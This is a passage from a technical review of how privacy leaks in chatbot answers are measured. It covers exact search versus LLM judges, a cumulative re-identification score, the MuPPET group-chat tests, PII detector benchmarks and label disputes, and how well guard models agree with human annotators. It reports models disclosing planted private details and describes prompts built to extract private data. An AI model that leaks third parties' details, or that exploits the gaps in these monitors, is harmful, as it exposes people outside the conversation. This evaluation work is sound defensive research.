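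Many of the disagreements between the exact search and the judge came from formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the number 5374005643 as 537-400-5643, and the search missed it because of the dashes. The Qwen 3.5 models often listed the personal details while reasoning and then replaced them with placeholders in the final answer. The search flagged the details in the reasoning, while the judge accepted the final answer. Whether these cases are leaks depends on whether users can read the reasoning.

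| Share of answers scored as safe | Exact search | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| Average of 24 models | 33.4% | 35.2% |

The differences partly cancel out, so the averages are close and understate how much the choice of method can matter. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice changes the result by almost ten percentage points.

Removing dashes and spaces before the search would catch reformatted phone numbers, but it wouldn't help with paraphrase or inference. "The house with the green door, two up from the bakery" can lead someone to Helen Marsh's home without giving her address. "She's skipping the champagne until the baby comes" discloses a pregnancy without naming it. A PII detector has little or nothing to mark in either sentence. An LLM judge can recognise what they imply, though it can also read too much into an innocent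 remark.

Neither method determines whether a disclosure was wrong. In the example with the dashes, Claude's answer described the number as a contact for an Attorney General's office. If that was correct, the supposed leak was a government office's phone number. Deniz and colleagues decided in advance which planted details the models should withhold, so the search and the judge only had to check whether the models disclosed them.

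In the benchmark, models disclosed the planted details 93.9% of the time on average when asked to paraphrase a document, but only 14.9% of the time when the request looked like a database query. Deniz and colleagues explain the difference by the wording of the requests, since a database query looks like an attempt to extract data and paraphrasing sounds harmless. That seems right, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to rewrite her own patient's record would expect the name to stay in, so the 93.9% is not an estimate of how often paraphrasing leaks personal information.

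Models that refused harmful requests weren't necessarily good at protecting personal details. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 99.4% of the benchmark's harmful prompts but withheld the planted details in only 33.1% of the privacy tests.

### Details that add up over several turns

A chatbot can also identify someone through several answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose a user wants to know who wrote an anonymous complaint. In three separate answers, the chatbot says that the writer is a mechanical engineer, lives in Eastbrook and is 54. Each detail fits many people, but all three together may fit only one. A detector that checks the answers one at a time may miss this leak because none of them contains a name or an identifying number.

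Lee, Park and Son (2026), in *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk…*, describe a program that keeps track of such details. It follows what users reveal about themselves and ignores what the chatbot says about them, but the same method could work on a chatbot's answers. The program keeps a separate record for each person in the conversation and calculates a score for each record:

R = (sum of W × r over all details) + 0.5 if there are at least two kinds of detail + another 1.0 if there are at least three

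The weight W depends on the kind of detail: 3.0 for a birth date, 2.5 for a postcode, 2.0 for a location, 1.5 for a job, employer or school, 1.0 for an age and 0.5 for a gender. The researchers chose these weights themselves. The factor r runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for rarer values, so an unusual job counts for more than a common one. The program raises an alarm when R exceeds 4.5 or when a record contains both a full name and a direct identifier, such as a phone number.

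Here is the score for the writer of the complaint if each detail has the highest rarity, r = 1.

| Answer | New detail | Score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical engineer | 1.5 |
| 2 | Lives in Eastbrook | 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 4.0 |
| 3 | Is 54 | 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 6.0 |

The alarm comes with the third answer, which on its own would have scored only 1.0.

Lee and colleagues tested the program on synthetic dialogues, including 95 in which users gave only indirect details like these. A version that checked each turn separately raised an alarm in 40.0% of the 95, while the full program, which accumulates evidence across turns, did so in 72.6%. When users gave a full name and a phone number or email address, both versions raised an alarm in 87.6% of dialogues. Every dialogue in these counts contained enough information to justify an alarm, so the results don't show how often the program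 would raise one in a harmless conversation.

The program counts only details detected with enough confidence, because its detectors make mistakes. A simpler version that counted every detected detail raised an alarm in 80.0% of the 95 dialogues, but its alarms were 6.6 turns away from the right moment on average, compared with 3.5 for the full program. The confidence requirement also makes the full program miss some leaks. In one of the paper's dialogues, a user mentions living in Irvine, working as a mechanical engineer and being 54, over 20 turns. The full program raised no alarm because its confidence in the individual details was too low.

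Even a correct alarm shows only that someone has become identifiable. Lee and colleagues also ran the program on 100 simulated conversations that other researchers had labelled for breaches of contextual integrity. It raised an alarm in 24 of the 40 conversations with a breach and in 32 of the 60 without one. Those 32 all involved appropriate sharing, such as a customer giving an email address to a service agent.

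### Conversations with several people

Everyone in a group chat reads the same answer, so it has to be appropriate for all of them. If an assistant knows three private facts about one member and the chat has 19 other members, there are 3 × 19 = 57 combinations of fact and reader, and the answer is a leak if it reveals even one fact to a reader for whom that disclosure is inappropriate.

MuPPET tests this with 562 synthetic workplace conversations. In each, an assistant speaks for one member of a team and has notes about that person that mix practical preferences with private matters, such as a health condition or immigration status. The conversation ends with a work question for the assistant. A good answer might be that the employee can't take on more shifts this month, without mentioning the illness behind it. Because a hint can reveal the illness, Ruzzetti and colleagues use an LLM judge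 that counts a strong implication as a leak.

A PII detector would probably miss most of these leaks. The colleagues already know the employee's name, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, has no category for illnesses.

To see whether groups make the task harder, the researchers also told the models in some tests that only the person who asked would see the answer. The table shows how often each model leaked.

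| Model | One reader | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |

Six of the seven models leaked more in groups, and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini roughly doubled. In both settings, the models had a note on who should not receive the sensitive information. In the main group test, which had no such note, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of conversations and Gemini in 39.1%.

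These rates partly reflect a strict definition. The employee hasn't said what colleagues may know, so MuPPET counts any disclosure of the private information as a leak. In a real team, some colleagues might already know about the illness, and the employee might prefer the assistant to explain the absence. Strict privacy instructions reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate from 49.0% to 9.3%, but the share of its answers that used the employee's preferences fell from 82.0% to 65.8%.

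Ruzzetti and colleagues looked for the causes of the leaks by asking the models separate questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the private information. The Llama models often lost track of the participants, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely did. Most of the leaks from GPT-5.5 and Gemini occurred where they had misjudged what was suitable for the whole group, or where they had answered all the separate questions correctly.

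A second model that checks the finished answer might catch some of the leaks that occur even when the chatbot interprets the situation correctly. It would need a record of who is in the chat and what each person already knows, which an operator may not have.

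## What benchmark scores of PII detectors show

A benchmark for PII detectors is a set of texts in which people or software have marked the personal information. A detector's score measures how closely its marks match these labels. The labels seldom record who was entitled to see the information, so the scores measure how well a detector finds personal information and are of little use for judging how well it recognises leaks. Even at finding personal information, the same detector can score 97% on one benchmark and 46% on another.

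### Privacy Filter's scores, from 0.97 to 0.46

OpenAI described Privacy Filter's accuracy as state of the art when it released the model in April 2026. The table shows F1 scores from OpenAI's own tests and from Uppala's later evaluation.

| Benchmark | Tested by | Unit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | de Bourcy and colleagues | Tokens | 0.974 |
| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | Tokens | 0.960 |
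| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | Exact spans | 0.926 |
| AI4Privacy, 2,000 texts | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.855 |
| Kiji, English customer support | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.596 |
| Nemotron-PII | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.559 |
| Gretel, English financial documents | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.554 |
| SPY, before extra training | de Bourcy and colleagues | Tokens | 0.545 |
| SPY, medical half | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.464 |

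The unit of scoring explains little of this range. On PII-Masking-300k, switching from tokens to exact spans lowers the score by 3.4 percentage points.

Preparing the labels differently can lower a score by about twice as much. Uppala's 2,000 texts probably also come from AI4Privacy's PII-Masking-300k, but the exact-span score on them is 7 points lower than OpenAI's. Even for its baseline score, OpenAI first removed labels from placeholders such as "Unknown", used rules to resolve some conflicting labels, and left out categories that Privacy Filter doesn't have.

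Scores drop most when the dataset changes, which can mean harder text, a different definition of personal information, or both. There is some evidence about which matters more for Nemotron-PII, a synthetic collection from NVIDIA. Hsu and Berlin tested Privacy Filter on email addresses and phone numbers only, and found an exact-span F1 of 0.922 on Nemotron-PII and 0.840 on AI4Privacy's texts. Nemotron-PII therefore seems to be easier for these two types, and Privacy Filter probably loses most of its points there on other categories. The comparison is rough, because Hsu and Berlin used their own labels and tuned the threshold for each category.

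Label rules also seem to affect scores on the financial documents. Privacy Filter's recall there was only 49%. Uppala attributes this to items such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which the Gretel collection labels but Privacy Filter has no category for.

Uppala's study is narrower than its 32 datasets suggest. They come from seven collections, with each language counted as a separate dataset, and 15 of them are general named-entity recognition datasets, which label names whether or not they are private.

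### How OpenAI corrected the labels

De Bourcy and colleagues found that many of Privacy Filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the dataset. They had GPT-5.4 review every span that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 judged that about 10,000 of these spans were personal information that the dataset should have labelled. These spans appeared in about 8,000 of the 47,728 test texts, or about one in six. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them, so its error rate on such spans is probably below 3%.

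Leaving these spans out of the error count raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968, so nearly half of the apparent false alarms were correct detections.

Recall rose only from 0.980 to 0.981, but the correction could not have lowered it much because GPT-5.4 reviewed only spans that Privacy Filter had marked. If a text mentions Helen Marsh and both the dataset's labels and Privacy Filter miss her name, that miss isn't counted. The dataset lacks labels in at least a sixth of its texts, so some misses probably went uncounted, and the true recall may be lower than 98%.

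OpenAI also tried the reverse check, on items that the dataset labelled but Privacy Filter did not flag. GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI kept the original labels. Some of the items counted as misses may therefore be labelling errors, so the true recall may be higher than reported.

### Other detectors on the same texts

Uppala also ran three other detectors on the English datasets. The table shows exact-span F1, with the best score in each row in bold. GPT-4o is an old model from 2024.

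| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | **0.855** | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Kiji | **0.596** | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Nemotron-PII | **0.559** | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Gretel | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | **0.576** |
| SPY, medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | **0.702** |
| SPY, legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | **0.587** |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six, by between 12 and 42 points. Presidio ran with its default settings, and switching off its noisier categories would probably narrow the gap. The GLiNER model was a general one from 2024 that was not trained specifically for personal information, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the current GLiNER models for PII perform.

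GPT-4o came first on three datasets without any training for the task. Its weaker results on the others may be partly due to differences in where labels begin and end, which Uppala suggests but does not test. AI4Privacy labels first and last names separately, and also separates streets from building numbers. A model that returns "Helen Marsh" as one string gets no credit under exact matching unless the scoring software joins the two labels.

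Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" from Privacy Filter outside finance, but the figures behind this advice are the share of alarms that were wrong, calculated from precision. On the two SPY datasets, that share was higher, at 68% and 69%. These tests can't measure how often Privacy Filter would interrupt a harmless answer, because the datasets contain so much personal information.

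### SPY and whose details count

SPY is a synthetic collection of 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) say they built it because most detectors treat every name as private, even that of Microsoft's chief executive. They count a detail as PII only if it belongs to the person who wrote the text.

They made the texts in four steps:

1. Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, wrote a question for a lawyer or doctor.
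2. It then worked in placeholders for the author's details, such as a personal email address, over two rounds.
3. Software replaced the placeholders with invented names, numbers and addresses.
4. Llama added details that had nothing to do with the author, such as the website of a company's legal team.

A detector should mark the details from the third step and leave those from the fourth unmarked. The table shows how well three programs did this on the medical texts. DeBERTa is a small language model that the researchers trained on the legal texts.

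| | Presidio | Llama 3 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, precision | 17% | 73% | 87% |
| Names, recall | 80% | 63% | 89% |
| Email addresses, precision | 38% | 93% | 98% |
| Email addresses, recall | 92% | 91% | 100% |

Presidio found 92% of the authors' email addresses, but 62% of what it flagged as email addresses counted as wrong. Most of these were probably real addresses that belonged to other people. If the benchmark had counted every email address, Presidio's precision would have been far higher with the same output.

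Privacy Filter had the same problem. On the medical texts, Uppala measured its recall at 82% but its precision at only 32%. GPT-4o's recall was 95%, and its F1 of 0.702 implies a precision of about 56%. It therefore marked fewer of the other people's details, even though it was instructed to mark all PII.

SPY's rule makes sense for people who want to remove personal information from their own questions before sending them to a chatbot. It is much less suitable for chatbot answers, because the chatbot is the author and the person who needs protection is often outside the conversation. A detector that applied SPY's rule perfectly might mark nothing in the answer that gives away Helen Marsh's address.

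### Learning a labelling policy from a few examples

de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter further on parts of SPY's training data and measured how well it then matched SPY's labels.

| Share of SPY's training data used | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

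SPY has 8,688 texts, so 1% of the training data is at most 87 texts. Privacy Filter can hardly have learned what a name or phone number looks like from so few. It could already recognize these, and mostly had to learn whose details count as PII in SPY. This is why precision more than doubled while recall rose by less than 8 points. Some of the gain in recall probably came from learning SPY's unusual account numbers, which de Bourcy and colleagues mention as a cause of misses.

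A low score on an unfamiliar benchmark can therefore mean that a detector follows a different policy, which an operator can often fix with little effort. However, the final score of 0.983 doesn't show that Privacy Filter would do as well on real letters to lawyers. The same pipeline generated the training and test texts, and a model can learn patterns in its output, such as introducing the author's details with "I can be reached at".

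Uppala's experiments with XLM-RoBERTa, the older multilingual model, also suggest that a few training examples can help a lot. After training on 100 German customer support texts, it scored 0.828, compared with 0.601 for Privacy Filter without extra training, though Uppala scored XLM-RoBERTa by the looser overlap rule. On AI4Privacy, again with 100 training texts, it scored 0.634 when it only had to separate personal from other text, and 0.360 when it also had to choose among 17 categories.

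In Uppala's tests, XLM-RoBERTa scored only 0.477 on SPY's medical texts after training on 3,592 of them, barely more than the 0.473 it reached with 1,000. DeBERTa, a similar kind of model, scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on every type of detail in those texts after training only on SPY's legal texts. A problem in the set-up seems a more likely cause of XLM-RoBERTa's low score than Uppala's explanation, that medical text needs more training examples. XLM-RoBERTa went through the data only three times, whereas Privacy Filter's best results on small shares of SPY came after 13 and 39 passes.

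### What happened when researchers relabelled two benchmarks

Hsu and Berlin also had GPT-5 Mini relabel two benchmarks, AI4Privacy's 500k collection and Nemotron-PII, using the definitions they had written for their detector's training data. Under these definitions, most numbers count as PII only if the text supports the category.

The largest disagreements on AI4Privacy were about card, driver's licence, passport, social security and tax numbers. In each of these categories, between 59% and 86% of the texts labelled positive in either set of labels were positive only in the original set. One such text reads, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" AI4Privacy labels the code as a passport number, but the sentence doesn't mention a passport or travel. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a paper on hiding personal details from chatbots, describes AI4Privacy's data as template-generated, which would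 explain such sentences. Software would insert a random passport number into a stock sentence and label it as a passport number, even if a reader couldn't tell what it was.

Hsu and Berlin checked this by searching for words that name the category, such as "passport", in all eight of the dataset's languages. These words appeared in 54.2% of the texts that were positive under both the old and new labels, but in 0.24% of those that were positive under the old labels alone. Looser clues such as "ID" or "payment" appeared in 80.4% of the first group and 27.5% of the second.

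Labels can greatly change a detector's score. Suppose 100 texts have a social security label, but only 20 of them mention social security. A detector reports the category in 19 of those 20 texts and in 4 of the other 80. Its recall is 23% under the original labels and 95% under labels that require a mention, although its output is the same. The next table shows this effect in the actual results for Hsu and Berlin's detector.

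| Category, AI4Privacy | Recall, new labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 0.923 | 0.237 |
| Driver's licence | 0.909 | 0.306 |
| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.394 |
| Passport number | 0.967 | 0.740 |
| Card number | 0.976 | 0.955 |

The gap for social security numbers is 69 percentage points. Other detectors also scored lower under the original labels. NVIDIA's GLiNER model, for example, fell from 0.494 to 0.126 on social security numbers.

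The small gap for card numbers suggests that the detector raises many false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. At least 59% of the texts originally labelled as containing a card number lost that label, yet the detector flagged 95.5% of the original set. It must therefore have flagged more than 90% of the texts that its makers' definition excludes, probably because 16 digits look like a card number in any context.

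On Nemotron-PII, the new labels mostly added items, chiefly IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network). Of the labeled IP addresses, 29% appeared only in the new labels. Almost all of these were inside web addresses, which Nemotron-PII labels only as web addresses. Hsu and Berlin's detector was 0.4 points ahead of NVIDIA's at finding IP addresses under the original labels and 27 points ahead under the new ones. NVIDIA's model had probably learned from Nemotron-PII's training data not to label these IP addresses separately. Whether the larger lead matters depends on whether the operator wants to hide IP addresses inside web addresses.

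Privacy Filter largely avoids the disagreement about categories because it puts 12 of AI4Privacy's number types, including passport, tax and card numbers, into a single account number category. It can get credit for marking YV9022888 without identifying what kind of number it is. This may be one reason it scored so well on PII-Masking-300k.

### How far to trust the new labels

As a check, Hsu and Berlin took 50 disagreements from each of the five AI4Privacy categories and 50 from Nemotron-PII's IP addresses. They asked two newer language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether the text supported the category. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the new labels in 68% of the AI4Privacy cases and 100% of the IP address cases, and Claude Opus 5 agreed in 72% and 98%.

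So the new labels are probably better overall, but a judge thought AI4Privacy's original label was right in about three out of ten sampled cases. Some of these cases are unclear, such as a request for "a copy of your $2469568". Others look like mistakes by GPT-5 Mini. For example, it rejected 756.0754.6599.08, which has the format of a Swiss social security number, because the sentence didn't say what the number was.

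The audit also can't reveal errors that both sets of labels share, because it covered only disagreements. The judges were language models, like GPT-5 Mini, and may make the same mistakes. Hsu and Berlin asked them whether the context supported the category, which is the test the new definition uses. Judges asked whether a stranger should see the number might have kept more of the original labels.

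If a user asks a chatbot for a colleague's passport number and it replies "It's YV9022888", the answer is a leak even though it never mentions a passport. Under Hsu and Berlin's definition, a detector that sees only the answer should ignore the code. AI4Privacy's seemingly careless label would be more useful here.

### Missing labels and merged benchmarks

Labels can also be incomplete on purpose. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked certain sensitive values through the messages that AI agents send each other while working together, and tested a detector that combined rules, NER and a language model. Measured against those values, the detector's precision was only 15.7%. But the messages also contained sensitive information that wasn't being tracked, and the researchers found some in 35% of the 40 apparent false alarms they inspected. If that sample is typical, the real precision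 was about 0.157 + 0.843 × 0.35 = 45%, though with only 40 cases it could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three fifths.

The detector's recall was 85.0% for values that were sensitive in themselves, 65.1% for those that depended on a format and 36.0% for those that were sensitive only in context. Some of the remaining false alarms were specific to this kind of text, because the detector mistook the agents' labels, such as "A1" and "A2", for personal information.

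Combining benchmarks provides more text but doesn't settle what counts as personal information. Pritesh Jha's *PIIBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named PII-Bench, merges ten public datasets into 2.37 million text sequences with 3.35 million labelled items of 48 types. The sources include synthetic PII, multilingual NER and financial text. As Hsu and Berlin point out, giving categories the same name doesn't change which examples the original annotators labelled. In a merged collection, a politician's name may be labelled in a sentence from a news dataset, while a similar name in a text from a privacy dataset is not. A detector can get both right only by recognising which dataset each text came from.

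*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues against scoring spans at all, because the scores don't capture what a reader could still work out about each person. Its benchmark of 675 documents therefore measures protection person by person. A detector could have a perfect span score and still leave in a clue such as Helen Marsh's green door.

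### Tests on conversations

PII-TRACE, which Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to the job of checking a chatbot because it consists of multi-turn conversations with AI assistants. It tests whether detectors can use context from the rest of the conversation. Hsu and Berlin report that the conversations are in several languages, come from a single source, and were labelled by frontier language models. They also cite the PII-TRACE paper's finding that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much harmless traffic.

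Perplexity, the AI search company, has published scores that show how far a detector can fall between two tests. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* is a detector for conversations with about 600 million parameters and nine categories. The documentation for an Apple version, Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, gives these results for the original model:

| Test | Texts | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|
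| AI4Privacy validation set | 47,728 | 0.950 |
| Perplexity's "v3 benchmark" | 13,479 | 0.530 |

The AI4Privacy texts seem to be the ones OpenAI used, since the number is identical. On the v3 benchmark, the detector found 75% of the labelled characters, but 59% of the characters it marked had no label. Its exact-span F1 was 0.470.

Perplexity doesn't describe the texts in the v3 benchmark, which may be PII-TRACE or a predecessor of it. Without knowing how the labels were made, readers can't easily tell how many of the extra marks were wrong. The result is still more persuasive than most vendors' figures, because Perplexity gains nothing from a test on which its own model does badly. It also suggests that a score of 95% on AI4Privacy is a very poor guide to how a detector will do elsewhere.

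### Language models as detectors

GPT-4o is old, so its scores in Uppala's table are a poor guide to what current language models can do. In the more recent tests on police reports and maths lessons, described earlier, newer models did much better than Presidio.

Training can make even a small, old model competitive. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini to find personal information in educational text. The trained model had about three times the precision of the alternatives, at nearly a tenth of the cost of Azure AI Language, Microsoft's commercial service. After a little extra training on a second dataset, it found 98.95% of the personal information there. As with SPY, this result measures how quickly the model adapts, not how well it does on text it has never seen.

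A language model's score also depends on the software that processes its output. HKU SPACE's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs* notes that models routinely return slightly wrong category names, such as DATE instead of DATES. A scorer that requires an exact match would count a correct detection as an error, so two teams could report different scores for the same model if they match names differently.

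Few studies use model-written text to compare detectors that need little compute with ones that need much more. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) does so, testing how well rules, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, GLiNER and an LLM judge detect personal information that reappears in models' reasoning. It measures F1, recall, delay and a version of F1 that gives more weight to riskier kinds of information. These measures are sensible for live use, where missing a card number is worse than missing a first name and users won't wait long for an answer.

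### Benchmarks from the makers of detectors

On 2 December 2026, the Lisbon company Opami launched a model that hides private data before an AI system reads it. *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Opami's own benchmark, its model missed 8.3% of private data and Google's tool missed 59.5%. These figures deserve little weight because Opami chose the texts, decided what counted as private, and presumably built its model to find just that. A miss rate also means little without a false positive rate, since a program that masked every word would miss no private data.

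A PII detector can score higher on its own maker's benchmark, even without cheating. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) estimates this advantage. GLiNER Guard found 87.1% of structured identifiers in a Russian dataset from its own makers, but 70.8% in one from another company. Some of the 16-point gap may exist because the second dataset is harder. The study therefore has a "no home dataset" rule for its comparisons. Even so, its own generator produced 83% of the identifiers in its British test, which could favour the engine that the study introduces.

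OpenAI's figures for Privacy Filter have a similar problem, but de Bourcy and colleagues published enough detail for others to examine them, including results on tests where the model did badly. OpenAI also released the model for anyone to download, so Uppala and Hsu and Berlin could run it themselves.

### Which benchmarks contain chatbot answers

Most of the scores above come from documents, forms or users' questions. The table shows what the main collections contain.

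| Collection | Texts | Chatbot answers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, including PII-Masking-300k | Synthetic texts from templates | No |
| Nemotron-PII | Synthetic texts from NVIDIA | No |
| Gretel | Financial documents | No |
| SPY | Synthetic questions to lawyers and doctors | No |
| PII-Bench | Synthetic descriptions of people, with a question | No, prompts |
| *PIIBench* | Ten merged PII, NER and financial datasets | Apparently not |
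| PUPA | 664 labelled turns from real WildChat conversations | Used mainly to test protection of prompts |
| WildChat | Real conversations with chatbots | Yes, but it comes without PII labels |
| PII-TRACE | Multi-turn assistant conversations | Yes |

Documents and prompts differ from chatbot answers in ways that affect the scores, such as how often they contain personal information. Each medical text in SPY contains about seven personal details about its author, while many chatbot answers contain none. Savkin and colleagues note that only 24% of the student essays in a 2024 detection contest contained any personal information. Precision is lower when personal information is rarer, as in the earlier example with 800 clean answers.

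Datasets of real conversations may underrepresent personal information. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers collect their chats, and some may have been more careful as a result. *Veil-Then-Reveal* warns of a stronger bias in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to post, because people are less likely to post chats that contain their personal details.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by running PII detectors on existing chatbot answers. SSP-Bench and MuPPET, the chatbot tests described in the previous section, produced thousands of answers from models that had been given known private details, so researchers could measure how many of the disclosed details the detectors find.

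## How guard models perform on privacy and on toxicity

Many guard models have a privacy category, which Perspective never had, so an operator might hope to replace both a toxicity filter and a PII detector with a single guard. In some tests, the best guards detect privacy violations about as well as hate when prompted specifically about privacy. But a guard's general "unsafe" label is a poor indicator that an answer reveals someone's personal information.

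### Which guards have a privacy category

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran many guards on answers to requests for private data and listed what each guard returns. The table covers some of the best known of these guards, along with Perspective API and Mistral's Shieldstral.

| Filter or guard | What it reports about privacy |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | Nothing |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Nothing specific, only whether a text is harmful |
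| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | A privacy code among its hazard codes |
| Nemotron Content Safety (NVIDIA) | A harmful label, which can rest on its "PII/Privacy" category |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Safety labels that cover privacy |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | A privacy label |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | An answer to any privacy question the operator writes |

WildGuard labels content only as harmful or not harmful, as DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues point out in *OneShield* (2025), so an operator can't tell whether an alarm concerns privacy or something else. *OneShield* describes OpenAI's moderation service as scanning for hate speech, harassment and other policy violations. An operator would need to check whether those include privacy violations before relying on the service without a PII detector.

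Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of harm categories suits every product. Shieldstral therefore lets operators write their own policies. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* includes PII detection among its sample policies.

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card recommends a separate question for each policy. It also gives the option of listing several kinds of harm in the instruction and asking only whether the content is unsafe. This takes less compute but produces a single score, which would not distinguish a leaked address from a racist joke.

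### Containing private data and helping someone obtain it

Guard models often apply a broader privacy rule than PII detectors do, and an answer can break that rule without containing any private detail. Here are three invented answers.

| Answer | Contains an address? | Helps someone find a private address? |
|---|---|---|
| "Helen Marsh lives at 27 Tanner's Row." | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't have Helen Marsh's address, but the town's property register lists it under her surname." | No | Yes |
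| "Your parcel will go to 14 Mill Lane, as you asked." | Yes | No |

A PII detector should mark the addresses in the first and last answers, but it can mark only Helen Marsh's name in the middle one. A guard with a rule against helping people find private data should flag the two answers about Marsh and pass the one about the parcel. Even if both programs work perfectly, their results differ on two of the three answers.

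Nakka and colleagues' own program therefore labels disclosure and assistance separately. In one case, a user asked a model for a named man's visa authorisation number, and the model gave four steps for obtaining it but not the number itself. That answer may count as assistance, but it discloses nothing that the user hadn't already typed.

Their definition of disclosure also covers more than names and numbers. It includes confirming a sensitive fact that nobody had established, such as that a particular person has a large credit line. A PII detector would probably mark only the person's name in such an answer.

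The opposite problem appears in da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, including 1,711 synthetic texts that contained personal information by design. Llama Guard assigned its privacy category to too few of these texts, so the researchers added the label to all 1,711 themselves. Perhaps a model trained to recognise harmful requests misses texts that merely list details such as a customer's name and account number. An operator can't assume that a privacy category will catch such details in answers.

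### How well guards agree with people

*PrivacyEvalClaw* is the most direct test of how well guards detect leaks. Nakka and colleagues wrote 25,000 prompts designed to make a model reveal private data. The prompts cover 70 kinds of information, including bank account numbers, home addresses and medical records, and name 50 people, mostly from the public archive of Enron's company emails. Five small language models answered every prompt, which gave 125,000 prompt-answer pairs. Other developers had altered two of the five models to refuse less.

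The researchers ran guards and LLM judges on these pairs, and their results often conflicted. The guards also varied widely in how many answers they classified as safe. This part of the study had no human labels, so it can't show which programs were right.

The researchers compared the programs' labels with those of human annotators on a sample of 350 pairs. The annotators judged that 218 of the answers disclosed private information and 132 did not. The next table shows how often each program gave the same label as the annotators.

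| Method | Agreement | Kappa | Disclosures flagged (estimate) | Other answers flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "disclosure" | 62.3% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of 12 guards | 50.69% | −0.022 | 56% | 59% |
| Best single guard | 69.21% | 0.343 | 76% | 41% |
| Majority vote of 5 LLM judges | 70.36% | 0.336 | 84% | 52% |
| Best single LLM judge | 80.34% | 0.599 | 78% | 15% |
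| Agent with tools, Qwen3.5-27B | 81.07% | 0.626 | 73% | 5% |
| Agent with tools, Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.43% | 0.708 | 79% | 4% |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the program and the annotators labelled answers independently, each at their usual rate. A program that always answers "disclosure" agrees with the annotators on 218 of 350 answers, or 62.3%. But p_e is also 62.3%, so the program's kappa is 0.

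The vote of 12 guards did worse than this constant answer. The vote's kappa is slightly below zero because it flagged disclosures a little less often than it flagged other answers, so it was useless for detecting whether an answer discloses private information.

The estimates in the last two columns are calculated from each method's agreement and kappa, together with the annotators' counts of 218 disclosures and 132 other answers. For the agent with Qwen3.6-Plus, the published figures fit only one result, in which it missed 46 of the 218 disclosures and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 132 answers. The remaining estimates are rougher because none of the other published percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 350. The researchers probably scored those methods on fewer pairs, perhaps because some programs returned no usable label. The estimates assume that the proportion of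 disclosures stayed the same.

If these figures are about right, the best guard, the best judge and the stronger agent each caught between 76% and 79% of disclosures. They differed mainly in false alarms. The guard wrongly flagged 41% of the answers that contained no disclosure, the judge 15% and the agent 4%.

The best judge was Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model from 2025 that had no special safety training as a guard. Nakka and colleagues asked it whether an answer disclosed private information, while many of the guards assessed whether the answer was harmful. The best guard, OpenThinker, was unusual among guards because its developers trained it to reason about privacy and safety rules in context. The specific question a model answers seems to matter more than the amount of safety training it has had. The researchers picked both models as the best after seeing the scores, so each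 would probably do a little worse on new answers.

### What the tools added

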